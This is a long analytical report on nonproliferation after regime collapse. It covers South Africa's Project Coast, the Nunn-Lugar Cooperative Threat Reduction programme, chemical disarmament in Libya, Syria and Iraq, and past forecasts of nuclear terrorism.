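It is not known whether Basson gave Libya anything, and no public evidence shows that Libya received agents or documents. Two associates testified that his dealings there were purely commercial, but one of them was a partner in the Libyan company. Basson told the court that he had earlier set up a group of foreign companies for Libyan financial backers, as cover for buying supplies, but this was part of his defence against fraud charges, so he had a reason to say it.

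### The hearing and the trial

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, held public hearings on Project Coast in June and July 1998. No country had ever made the scientists and managers of such a programme account for it in public. Mandela's government asked the commission to hear them in private, partly because it feared they would reveal something useful to other weapons programmes. The commission refused, but agreed not to publish technical documents. It found that Knobel and the rest of the military command had been grossly negligent in funding work they didn't understand.

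Basson's criminal trial began in October 1999. Prosecutors asked the judge, Willie Hartzenberg, to step down, and he refused. In April 2002 he acquitted Basson of every charge, accepting among other things that the 1997 deal had involved small arms and not Ecstasy. South Africa's medical council found Basson guilty of unprofessional conduct in 2013, but a court later set those proceedings aside because of doubts about the panel's impartiality.

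### Strains for sale

In 2002 Daan Goosen, Roodeplaat's first managing director and a witness at the hearings, offered the United States a collection of bacterial strains from the programme. The *Washington Post* reported the following year that he wanted $5 million and permission for himself and 19 colleagues and relatives to settle in America. He sent a sample as proof, but the Americans turned him down.

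The offer failed, but it matters because it showed that a former manager could still get hold of strains nine years after the stocks were supposedly destroyed, without the state knowing. Like most known defectors, he went to a government that would have locked them away.

### Who certified the end

The nuclear programme and Project Coast differed most in who confirmed that they had ended. Armscor dismantled the bombs, the AEC received the uranium, and the IAEA checked their records against each other and against the enrichment plant's output, so a thief would have had to falsify all of these. For Project Coast, the officer who had bought, stored and distributed the substances also reported their destruction.

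The nature of the weapons made this worse, since inspectors can add up the uranium from one plant but cannot do the same for a freezer of cultures. The Biological Weapons Convention also had no inspectors, only annual declarations, and South Africa's were misleading. From 1996 to 2000 the democratic government kept declaring a purely defensive programme that began in 1987, although scientists had publicly testified otherwise. American and British experts received a three-day briefing, but it came from the project officer. South Africa had won praise for disclosing its bombs, whereas an honest account of Coast would have exposed officials to prosecution.

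The IAEA had accounted for South Africa's uranium but not for the people involved in its nuclear programme. In 2007 Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer in South Africa whose firm had supplied the enrichment programme, pleaded guilty to charges that included helping Abdul Qadeer Khan's network make enrichment equipment for Libya. Suppliers were one of the two subjects the inspectors had agreed not to ask about.

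## What did the Nunn-Lugar programme achieve?

South Africa dismantled its six bombs by itself, but the states that inherited the Soviet arsenal couldn't afford to, so the United States paid for much of the work. The programme's official name is Cooperative Threat Reduction, but it is usually called Nunn-Lugar after the senators who proposed it, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. It helped Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan get rid of the nuclear weapons on their territory, and it helped Russia scrap missiles, bombers and submarines. It also paid for fences around Russian warheads and bomb material, a plant to destroy nerve agent, and research grants for weapons scientists. Officials could count the scrapped missiles, but it is much harder to say how many thefts the fences prevented or how many scientists stayed in their home countries because of a grant.

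### How it worked

Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar law in November 1991, three months after the coup in Moscow. It let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help the Soviet Union and its successors destroy weapons, move and store them safely, and stop them from spreading. Nunn told his colleagues that they were about to see either the greatest destruction of nuclear weapons in history or the greatest proliferation of them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, last revised in November 2015, gives most of the official figures for what followed.

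Before work could start in Russia, the two governments had to settle who would be liable for accidents, whether Russia could tax the aid, and what the Americans would be allowed to see. They did this in the umbrella agreement of 1992. American agencies then negotiated separate projects with Russian ministries and hired contractors to supply equipment or put up buildings. Pentagon contracting rules required Russia to let American officials check that the equipment worked and that staff were using it for the agreed purpose. From the 1997 fiscal year, the energy and state departments ran parts of the effort with their own budgets.

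Russia agreed to the programme mainly because it had little money. It had promised in arms treaties to scrap missiles and chemical weapons, which was expensive, and it wanted to keep its warheads from thieves as much as the Americans did. Russian officials accepted fences and railway equipment but kept foreigners out of many buildings in the nuclear weapons complex, so the Americans never had a full picture of how well Russia protected the material inside.

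Other countries joined later. In 2002 the United States promised $10 billion over ten years to continue the work, and the other members of the G8 group of large economies promised up to $10 billion between them, including $2 billion from Russia.

### Missiles, bombers and three republics

When the Soviet Union collapsed, it had more than 11,000 nuclear warheads on long-range weapons in four republics. The Pentagon's scorecard for the programme, as of January 2014, listed:

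- 7,616 warheads deactivated
- 2,531 missiles eliminated
- 1,187 launchers and silos eliminated
- 155 bombers eliminated
- 33 submarines eliminated

A warhead counted as "deactivated" once the military had taken it off its missile or bomber, even if nobody had destroyed it. Russia dismantled warheads itself, and by unclassified estimates it had inherited more than 30,000 of all kinds. The scorecard also can't be read as a share of the force that existed in 1991. The Soviet Union had about 2,340 long-range missiles deployed on land and at sea that year, fewer than the programme says it eliminated, so the total must include spares or other types of missile.

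The programme's best result was in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which all agreed in 1994 to give up every nuclear weapon on their territory. The Congressional Research Service says that American promises of money and technical help made it easier to win their agreement. Congress spent $594 million on scrapping long-range weapons in Ukraine, $64.6 million in Kazakhstan and $3.3 million in Belarus. Russia received about $1.8 billion for the same purpose. Ukraine's own analysts had already advised against keeping the weapons because of the expense, and American money helped pay to get rid of them.

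The programme deserves only part of the credit for the withdrawal. The last tactical weapons left Ukraine in May 1992, six months after Congress passed the law, and the Soviet military had removed such weapons from most of the other republics before the law existed. American aid mattered much more for the strategic weapons, which took until 1996 to reach Russia.

Some of the work continued long after that. Ukraine still had 160 rocket motors from one type of missile in storage in the mid-2010s, because the two governments had failed for years to agree on how to dispose of them.

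### Trains, fences and bomb material

Warheads are most vulnerable during transport, so the programme's early purchases included armoured blankets, storage containers and safer railway wagons. Later budgets paid for the shipments themselves. The Pentagon's budget request for 2014 described about 48 trainloads, carrying between 1,000 and 1,500 warheads to safer storage sites or dismantlement plants.

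The Energy Department improved security at storage sites in two stages. Rapid upgrades came first: hardened doors, new locks, fences and movable barriers. Comprehensive upgrades then added detectors, central alarm stations and electronic access control, designed for each site. The department identified 105 nuclear sites that needed help, and finished the military ones in this order:

| Type of site | Number | Upgrades finished |
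|---|---|---|
| Navy stores of nuclear fuel | 11 | End of 2004 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces sites | 25, on 11 bases | October 2007 |
| Navy warhead stores | 39 | 2009 |
| Sites of the directorate that guards warheads | 9 | 2009 |

The navy sites alone held about 4,000 warheads and 60 tonnes of material that could be used in bombs. Two of the well-documented thefts of the 1990s were from naval facilities, so it made sense to work there.

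Factories and laboratories in the former Soviet Union held about 600 tonnes of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium, roughly 500 of them at sites belonging to what is now Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. The US Energy Department helped to improve security at sites that held well over half of the 600 tonnes. At Mayak, in the Urals, the Pentagon spent about $480 million on containers and a fortified store that could hold the material from 25,000 warheads.

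In 1994 an American team also flew a stock of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan with that government's consent. Under a separate commercial deal, Russia diluted uranium from old warheads and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations. Unlike a fence, these measures need no maintenance that a future government could neglect.

### Nerve agent and germs

Russia declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest stockpile in the world, and said it couldn't afford to destroy them. The Pentagon spent roughly $1 billion on the problem, most of it on a destruction plant at Shchuch'ye, east of the Urals, where Russia stored nearly half of its artillery shells filled with nerve agent. Construction began in March 2003 and the plant opened in March 2009. The Congressional Research Service credits the plant with destroying about 5,450 tonnes, around a seventh of the Russian total.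 Germany led a European group that built another plant, for blister agents. Russia missed its 2012 treaty deadline but eventually destroyed the whole declared stockpile.

Results on biological weapons depended on which government controlled the site. The new states outside Russia mostly welcomed help, partly because the Russian military had abandoned laboratories there, some of which local officials had never heard of. American money helped destroy the anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and decontaminate the open-air test site on an island in the Aral Sea. It also paid for better security at 39 laboratories in Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

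In Russia the Americans could work at some of the formerly secret civilian institutes. Jonathan Tucker's 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology mentions $1.5 million for protecting the virus collection at Vector. But Russia never let them work at several key laboratories run by its defence ministry, which had controlled the Soviet stockpiles of biological weapons.

Diplomats had also tried to open those laboratories through a 1992 agreement under which Russia, the United States and Britain would visit one another's sites, starting with non-military ones. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*, the process ended in 1996, partly because the three governments couldn't agree terms for visits to military sites. It adds that many of the officers who had managed the Soviet programme went on to control both Russia's biodefence work and the commission that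 was supposed to oversee disarmament. As with Project Coast in South Africa, the people who had run the weapons programme were certifying that it had ended.

Money had little influence on this because the defence ministry could do without American fences, and it had more to lose from American visitors than did an institute whose scientists had gone unpaid for months.

### Paying scientists to stay

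Western governments also tried to give weapons scientists a reason to stay in their own countries, mainly through the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow and a sister centre in Kyiv for Ukraine. The Moscow centre, whose funders included the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia, paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, usually through grants worth $400 to $700 a month. That was several times the average scientist's salary of about $100, but far less than the $5,000 that Iranian recruiters offered some biologists.

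By early 1999 the centre had spent nearly $190 million and was supporting 17,800 scientists, of whom only 1,055 were biologists from the former weapons institutes. It had begun with nuclear and missile experts and moved slowly into biology because much biological research can serve both medicine and weapons.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, warned that the centre could not by itself stop determined espionage, and that scientists could pass on secrets without emigrating. One or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave American atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, might be enough. Parrish and Robinson (2000) thought the danger was shifting from Russian scientists moving abroad to foreign students coming to learn from them. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranians at a technical university in St Petersburg on grounds of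 national security.

### What 602 scientists said

The best evidence on whether the grants worked comes from a survey by Deborah Ball, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reported that a fifth of the scientists surveyed would consider working in a "rogue" state. An earlier conference abstract, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, described the sample as 602 physicists, chemists and biologists and listed the countries as North Korea, Iran, Syria and Iraq.

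*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, says that half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12% had applied and failed, and 38% had never applied. Among those with a Western grant, 12% were willing to move to one of the four countries for work, compared with 25% of everyone else. Russian grants made no such difference. Older scientists, women and people living near Moscow were less likely to consider going. Scientists who had done weapons research were neither more nor less likely than the rest.

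Chance can hardly explain a gap that large. With about 300 people in each group, its standard error is

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 301 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 301) ≈ 3 percentage points,

and the gap is 13 points. (The true error is probably somewhat larger, because the respondents came from only twenty institutes and colleagues tend to think alike.) There is a small puzzle in the published figures, though. If half the sample answered 12% and the other half 25%, the overall share should be 18.5%, yet the summary gives 21%. Missing answers or weighting could account for this.

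It is less certain whether the grants caused the difference. Ball concluded that "the programs work", but the grants weren't awarded at random. A scientist who applies for Western money may already speak English, have friends in Western laboratories and be reluctant to work in Iran. The fairest comparison would be with the 70 or so people who applied and were refused, since they also wanted to work with the West, but the lecture summary groups them with people who never applied. The finding about Russian grants supports Ball's case a little, because it suggests that the effect isn't only due to good scientists winning grants and having better prospects at home. It doesn't rule out that the scientists who won Western grants already preferred the West.

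The survey also missed the people who had designed and built nuclear weapons, because the atomic ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes. The State Department's science-centre programme paid for the survey to evaluate its own work.

Scientists who would consider a job in Iran might also never take one, and the job need not involve weapons. If grants caused the full 13-point gap, the Moscow centre's 17,800 grants would have left about 2,300 fewer scientists open to such an offer. Yet journalists in the 1990s could name or describe only about five biologists who had gone to Iran. Schweitzer wrote in 2000 that few weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. The grants may have helped a great many people who would not have gone abroad anyway.

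### Was it too slow?

The most obvious complaint about Nunn-Lugar is that it took too long. Congress first funded the design of the Mayak store in the 1993 fiscal year, but the store didn't take in any nuclear material until July 2006. Russia would not say exactly how many warhead stores needed work, and the two governments didn't reach agreements on access until February 2003. In 2001, when the programme was nearly ten years old, a task force for the Energy Department called the possible theft of weapons or material in Russia the most urgent unmet threat to American security.

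The delay did harm. Every known theft involving kilograms of uranium came to light between 1992 and 1995, when the programme had barely begun its work on buildings. But secrecy explains much of the delay, and the work sped up when presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin took an interest. After they agreed in February 2005 to hurry, the Energy Department finished its work at the Rocket Forces sites almost two years ahead of schedule.

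American spending was also modest. Congress gave the Energy Department's material-protection programme about $6.4 billion between 1993 and 2014, or roughly $290 million a year, and some of that went to countries other than Russia. Bunn wrote in 2013 that the department was spending about $1.8 billion a year on security for its own sites.

### Did it pay for Russian weapons?

Critics in Washington also worried that each dollar of aid for scrapping old missiles freed a dollar for Russia to spend on new ones. How much this matters depends on what Russia would have done without the aid. In the early 1990s it often could not pay its guards and scientists, so the fences America paid for would probably not have been built otherwise. The sums were also modest, as the $1.8 billion for scrapping Russian long-range weapons came to about $80 million a year.

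The objection became stronger as Russia recovered. By 2012 the Russian government could pay for most of the remaining work and, according to some observers, was more than willing to. From then on, American money would indeed have freed Russian money for other uses.

Some conservative members of Congress made a related argument about biology, saying that joint research on dangerous diseases could help Russia keep its weapons teams together. Anne Harrington, who coordinated the State Department's work with former weapons scientists, replied that Russia would study those diseases anyway, so it was better to know the scientists and steer them towards peaceful work. Joint projects also got American researchers into laboratories that had been top secret. Both sides had a point, because a grant that keeps a team from working for Iran also keeps it available to Russia. For anyone worried mainly about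 leaks, that drawback is worth accepting, since the Russian government already has the knowledge.

### Did it last, and did it matter?

Fences need repairs and alarms need people to answer them, so in the later years American officials spent much of the money on training centres, spare parts and maintenance. In June 2013 they handed responsibility for 18 warhead stores and five rail transfer points to the Russian defence ministry. Since then, Americans have had no way to check under the programme whether the equipment still works.

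The main difficulty in judging the programme is working out what would have happened without it. In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on science, thought the West might have only a marginal influence on the overall course of events in the former Soviet Union, but still recommended trying to reduce specific risks. In a 2012 study, the National Academy of Sciences criticised how officials measured success. It said they should first define what each project was meant to achieve and how that made the United States safer, which it found especially hard for projects that trained people or built relationships.

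Seizures of stolen uranium fell sharply after 1995, but the Energy Department finished securing most of the military sites about a decade later. Early work at a few sites may have contributed to the drop, but so may better pay, more alert managers, or thieves learning not to look for buyers in public. The seizures therefore don't settle whether the security upgrades reduced theft, and the case for the upgrades rests on common sense. Searches and a detector at the gate would have made it much harder for Leonid Smirnov to carry uranium home from his factory.

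The case that the programme made a difference is stronger for the missiles and the three republics, because there is evidence of what else could have happened. Ukraine's officers had physical control of warheads in 1992, and its government seriously studied keeping them. No one can prove that it would have kept them without American money, but that money made its promise to disarm easier to keep by covering part of the cost.

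### How Russia left

In mid-2012 American diplomats sent Russia a draft to extend the umbrella agreement with few changes. Russia had signed the original when it was broke, and its officials now complained that Americans could enter Russian nuclear sites while Russians had no similar access to American ones. Some American analysts thought the complaint was reasonable, but Pentagon rules made it hard to give up inspections of equipment the Pentagon had bought. In October 2012 Russian officials said they were ready to let the agreement lapse.

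The Nunn-Lugar agreement with Russia expired on 17 June 2013. Three days earlier, the United States and Russia had signed a narrower agreement, based on a treaty that European countries used for environmental work in Russia. The new agreement allowed cooperation on nuclear material and the dismantling of submarines, but the Russian defence ministry took no part, so joint work on warheads, missiles and chemical weapons stopped.

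The Energy Department expected to keep working with Rosatom. Then Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and members of Congress began asking why the United States was still helping. Late that year Russia told the Americans that it would no longer accept help with protecting its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. It also closed the science centre in Moscow. Congress, in its defence act for the 2016 fiscal year, barred the Energy Department from spending nonproliferation money on contracts with Russia unless the energy secretary granted a waiver.

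Partly because of this, the Pentagon's spending on the programme fell from $581 million in 2014 to $365 million in 2015, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fiscal Year 2016 Budget Estimates* (2015). The fall also reflected finished work, including projects in other countries.

### The programme in 2026

The programme still exists but now works mainly outside Russia. The Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* lists its tasks as reducing biological threats, stopping weapons materials at borders, improving nuclear and chemical security, and transporting, eliminating and disposing of weapons. It can still work only with governments that agree to take part.

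Congress gave the programme $282.8 million for the 2026 fiscal year, less than the $400 million the original law allowed, even before adjusting for 35 years of inflation. The Defense Department has asked for $221.3 million for 2027, a 22% cut that it says fits new defence priorities and gets allies to carry more of the burden. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the department's 2026 budget at about $1 trillion, so the programme receives roughly 28 cents of every $1,000. The Energy Department's work on nuclear material has its own budget.

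Officials have considered much deeper cuts. WIRED's *Pentagon Cuts Threaten Programs That Secure Loose Nukes* described internal memos about them. The memos warned that any reduction would increase the risk from disease and make it easier for adversaries to develop weapons. An unnamed Pentagon official told the magazine that a cut of more than 60% would cripple the work, and that abolishing it was also an option.

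## Did cooperative securing work outside the former Soviet Union?

Cooperative securing worked in Libya and Syria for the weapons that the two governments declared. Foreign teams removed or destroyed them, and nobody has reported a theft of declared chemical agent during the fall of either regime. But Muammar Gaddafi and Bashar al-Assad also hid weapons, and Assad kept using his. Iraq had no government to cooperate with after the American-led invasion of 2003, and looters stripped sites that international inspectors had monitored for years.

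### Libya before the uprising

In December 2003 Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Asharq Al-Awsat (2014) reported that he wanted to stop being an international outcast and restore relations with Western governments. Those governments had also caught him that October, when they stopped a ship carrying parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network to Libya. Within a few months of the announcement, American planes and a ship had taken away the centrifuge equipment and bomb drawings that the network had supplied.

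Libya's last highly enriched uranium was harder to get out. In November 2009, Russia was ready to fly home 5.2 kg of it, in used reactor fuel, but Libya refused to release it. American diplomatic cables later published by WikiLeaks describe the casks sitting under light guard while Gaddafi's son complained that Libya had not received the benefits it expected. The uranium left about a month later, fourteen months before the uprising.

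The chemical weapons took much longer. According to Arms Control Today's *Last CW Materials Removed from Libya*, Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004 and declared nearly 25 tonnes of sulphur mustard, which blisters skin and lungs, and 1,390 tonnes of precursors, the chemicals used to make such agents. It destroyed its declared bombs that March. But it began destroying the mustard only in October 2010, and a heating unit in the plant broke down the following February, just as the protests against Gaddafi began. In those four months the plant had destroyed about 13.5 tonnes. At that rate the rest would have taken less than four more months, so Libya failed to finish before the protests because it had taken six and a half years to start.

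### Libya after Gaddafi

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states obey the convention, sent inspectors back to Libya in November 2011. The new government had invited them to check whether anyone had diverted chemicals from the depot at Ruwagha, in the desert hundreds of kilometres south of Tripoli (OPCW, 2011). They found the whole declared stock intact, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Libyan chemical weapons stockpile intact* (2011).

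The new government also told them that it had found undeclared mustard weapons. These raised Libya's total to 26.3 tonnes, according to Arms Control Today's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent*, so Gaddafi had hidden only about 5% of his mustard by weight. However, the hidden part included filled artillery shells and aerial bombs, which an armed group could have used much more easily than bulk mustard.

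Inspectors knew how much declared mustard there should be, so they could tell that nobody had taken any. They had no figure for the hidden shells, so nobody can rule out that some disappeared during the war. NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview* concludes that the full extent of the stock Libya inherited is still undetermined.

Germany, Canada and the United States helped Libya restart the plant in 2013. By early February 2014 Libya had disposed of its last filled weapons. *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* (Libya Herald, 2014) lists these as 517 artillery shells, eight bombs and 45 bomb components. The remaining precursors were less dangerous and stayed until 2016, when foreign ships took them to Germany to be destroyed. The OPCW announced the end of that work in January 2018, fourteen years after Gaddafi's decision.

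The OPCW was not responsible for Libya's uranium concentrate, a raw material that must be enriched before it can be used in a bomb, and a large stock stayed in the country. In March 2023 IAEA inspectors reported that ten drums, holding about 2.5 tonnes, had gone missing from a site outside the Libyan government's control. Most of the missing material soon turned up.

The worst leak was of conventional weapons, which the 2003 deal did not cover. American officials estimated that Gaddafi had bought about 20,000 shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. Andrew Shapiro, a US assistant secretary of state, said in February 2012 that American and Libyan teams had secured about 5,000 missiles and components. NATO bombing had destroyed an unknown number of the others in their bunkers, and militias kept many of the rest. United Nations investigators later traced Libyan arms of many kinds to Mali and about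 a dozen other countries. Rifles and missiles spread easily because many armed groups already wanted them and knew how to use them, whereas a thief would have had to search for someone who wanted mustard agent.

### Syria's declared stock

Assad agreed to disarm under much more pressure than Gaddafi. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people by the American count. The United States threatened air strikes, then joined Russia, Assad's ally, in pressing him to give up his chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to *Assad's chemical legacy*, published by Defence24.

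Syrian forces drove the chemicals to the port of Latakia during a civil war, and Danish and Norwegian ships carried them away. The last load left in June 2014, nine months after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. An American crew on a ship in the Mediterranean neutralised the most dangerous chemicals, and other countries destroyed the rest.

In the summer of 2014 Islamic State, the jihadist group that had just seized the Iraqi city of Mosul, overran several Syrian army bases. Syria's declared chemicals had already left the country, so the removal worked as a way to prevent leakage, though nobody can know whether the group would otherwise have reached a chemical depot.

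Cooperative securing failed to disarm Assad. Inspectors concluded that his forces dropped sarin on Ltamenah in March 2017 and on Khan Shaykhun that April. They also found that his forces used chlorine, which has so many civilian uses that no agreement could remove it from a country. These attacks weren't leaks, because Assad still controlled the weapons, but they showed that he had kept or rebuilt part of his arsenal. If his government collapsed, looters could still get nerve agent. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, which they had never done to any state.

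The inspectors had suspected for years that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was false. Since 2014 they had listed 26 questions about it, some involving large quantities of chemical agent, and had settled only seven.

### After Assad

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the rebel group that overthrew Assad in December 2024, had promised to protect chemical sites and never use the weapons, as the British diplomat True noted in *OPCW 66th Meeting of the Executive Council*. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites within days of his fall, without waiting to see whether the group would keep its word. Bombing can keep weapons from looters, but it can also scatter chemicals and destroy the evidence that inspectors need to work out what was there.

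The head of the OPCW visited Damascus in February 2025 and spoke of a reset after "eleven years of obstruction", according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). Inspectors began site visits the next month. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that more than 100 others may have had some connection with the programme.

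By May 2026 the inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and judged that at least four might have to be declared. If the same proportion held for the hundred or so undeclared locations, Assad would have hidden about 20 sites. This crude estimate may be too high, because inspectors presumably went to the most suspicious places first, or too low, because they had not finished analysing their samples and documents.

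The inspectors' biggest discovery that month was dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites near the coast and in central Syria. Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) reported that some of the bombs were of the type Assad's air force had dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and that some of the rockets matched those fired at Ghouta. Syria's representative at the OPCW said the teams had also recovered ingredients for sarin. At another site, inspectors had already found buried, decaying barrels with traces of two chemical warfare agents.

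At least one set of items, 75 cylinders, has disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area that inspectors visited in January 2026, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The OPCW's May report describes the cylinders only as undeclared. They may have held only industrial gas, or someone may have sold them as scrap, but they went missing after the government had told the inspectors about the site.

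Former officials are another danger, since they may be the only people who know where some of the weapons are. Randa Slim of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, told Military Times that they had an economic motive to sell materials to groups such as Hezbollah or Islamic State. Syria has arrested 18 suspects, including several former major generals, according to JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*. Arrests stop those people from selling materials, but they also give their colleagues a reason to run or keep quiet, and the OPCW relies on interviews with former officials. In Russia, the West paid people with weapons knowledge to stay where they were, but doing the same in Syria would be hard to defend to survivors of the Ghouta chemical attack.

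### Where Syria stands in late 2026

The new government has been far more open than Assad's. By June it had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents and helped with 32 inspection visits, according to its UN envoy, quoted in UN News' *Syria*. That month it amended the old declaration, adding a facility, an ingredient for nerve agent, empty munitions and two storage sites. Infobae's *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad* (2026) reported that inspectors had confirmed the new lists were accurate. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July.

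In August Syria destroyed 42 aerial bombs under inspection, the first such destruction there since 2014. The bombs were empty, so destroying them reduced the danger less than destroying chemical ingredients would. In July the OPCW's council had approved a plan to destroy some of the stock at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus, including materials for a nerve agent, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). When the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, addressed its members on 24 November, the destruction she cited as complete was that of the bombs. She added that earlier that month a team had found what it believed was more equipment from the programme, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026), written for Syria's state news agency.

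Regional threats and a shortage of money at the OPCW, both outside Syria's control, could slow the work. In March 2026 threats in the region forced inspectors to leave for several weeks. In October Dallafior warned that the OPCW was running out of money because members, above all the United States, had not paid their dues on time, and that it might have to cut its missions to Syria, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. Britain has given £3.5 million for the Syrian work since Assad fell, about a sixtieth of what Congress gave the Nunn-Lugar programme for 2026 alone.

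### Iraq after the invasion

United Nations inspectors destroyed most of Iraq's chemical weapons in the 1990s, and the IAEA removed the country's highly enriched uranium by 1994. They left some less dangerous materials under seal, including natural and low-enriched uranium at Tuwaitha, the main nuclear site, and about 340 tonnes of high explosives at Al Qaqaa, south of Baghdad. The inspectors withdrew just before the invasion in March 2003. Saddam Hussein's government fell on 9 April, and for weeks hardly anyone guarded the sites.

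At Tuwaitha, looters emptied uranium compounds out of drums and took the drums home to store water. The Americans let a small IAEA team return in June 2003, and it accounted for all but at least 10 kg of the compounds, which were of little use for a weapon. The explosives at Al Qaqaa all disappeared. Iraqi officials told the IAEA in October 2004 that looters had taken them after 9 April 2003. Some American officials suggested that Saddam's government had moved them earlier, but a television crew travelling with American troops had filmed what appeared to be sealed explosives there on 18 April.

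The IAEA also saw in satellite images that people had dismantled whole buildings in Iraq that had held equipment it monitored. Missile engines that UN inspectors had tagged turned up in scrapyards in Jordan and the Netherlands. Luckily, most of the looters seem to have wanted metal and containers, not weapons. The United States flew out nearly two tonnes of low-enriched uranium in 2004, and Iraq sold about 550 tonnes of uranium concentrate to a Canadian company in 2008.

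The attempt to employ Iraq's weapons scientists also came late. In May 2003 the occupation authorities dissolved the state body that ran the arms industry, which put its staff out of work. The State Department did not announce a scheme to find civilian jobs for weapons scientists until that December. By then the Americans were holding some senior scientists prisoner, and it was becoming dangerous for Iraqis to be seen working with Americans. Some of Iraq's chemical specialists later joined Islamic State.

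### What the successes had in common

| State | Who consented | Who had access | Done before the regime fell | What escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Gaddafi, then the new government | IAEA and OPCW inspectors, American and British teams | Nuclear equipment removed; 54% of declared mustard destroyed | No declared mustard; many portable missiles |
| Syria | Assad, under threat of air strikes, then the new government | OPCW inspectors, whom Assad obstructed | All declared agents removed | 75 cylinders; perhaps hidden items |
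| Iraq | Nobody after the invasion | American troops; the IAEA briefly | Highly enriched uranium removed; most chemical weapons destroyed | About 340 tonnes of explosives; equipment and a little uranium |

Removal from the country was the most reliable protection. Looters could not reach Iraq's highly enriched uranium, Libya's centrifuges or Syria's declared agents, because all of them were abroad before the regimes fell. Seals did not protect the explosives at Al Qaqaa once the guards had gone. Libya's remaining mustard survived a war inside the country, but it was in a remote desert and would have been hard to move or sell.

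Cooperative securing also required a government able to agree to it, although that government didn't have to be sincere. Gaddafi wanted better relations and Assad wanted to avoid air strikes. Both cheated, but they still let foreigners take away a great deal. Their successors were more cooperative, probably because they wanted recognition and had no reason to protect the secrets of people they had overthrown. Iraq had no government of its own for more than a year after Saddam fell, and the looting was over long before it got one.

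Cooperative securing partly succeeded in Libya and Syria even though neither country made a full declaration. The omissions limited what could be achieved, because inspectors could not remove weapons they didn't know about, or tell later whether any were missing. South Africa's account of its nuclear weapons had been much closer to complete.

Time mattered too, but Libya didn't finish in more than seven years, while Syria got every declared chemical out in nine months during a civil war. Fear of air strikes explains part of the difference. The method explains much of the rest. Libya had to get a destruction plant working in the desert before it could dispose of its mustard, whereas Syria shipped its chemicals abroad for other countries to destroy.

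## Why did the forecast terrorist attacks with leaked weapons not happen?

No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear bomb. The few groups and individuals who got chemical or biological help from a state's experts or laboratories killed dozens of people, while forecasters had feared tens of thousands of deaths. The most likely reason is that hardly any group wanted such weapons enough to work on them for years, and those that did lacked the skill. Better security also helped, but mostly after the years when Soviet uranium was easiest to steal. The evidence for this ranking is thin, because there is little record of what prevented attacks that never happened.

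### The forecasts

People worried about nuclear terrorism before the Soviet collapse. Bunn thinks the first official warning came in 1967, when an American advisory group wrote that terrorists might get hold of nuclear material and make a crude bomb. Nuclear terrorism became a leading public fear after al-Qaeda's attacks of September 2001.

The best-known forecast came from Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official. He wrote in his 2004 book, *Nuclear Terrorism*, that if governments kept doing what they were doing, a nuclear terrorist attack on America was more likely than not in the following decade. In a later article for Harvard's Belfer Center, he repeated the condition and gave the deadline as 2014. In an article also titled *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) recalled the forecast as covering an attack anywhere in the world. He had also bet colleagues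 $51 against their $49 that an attack would happen by the end of 2014. He was happy to lose, and then forecast a 51% or higher chance of an attack before the end of 2024, a deadline that has also passed.

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) collected a wider range of opinion. Senator Lugar, who co-wrote the Nunn-Lugar law, sent questions to 132 specialists, and 85 answered, including Allison and Sam Nunn. On average they put the chance of a nuclear attack by anyone in the next ten years at 29.2%, and 79% thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry it out. Their average estimates for major terrorist attacks were 32.6% for biological weapons, 30.5% for chemical weapons and 39.8% for a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Lugar thought the chance of at least one of these four kinds of attack might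 be as high as 70%.

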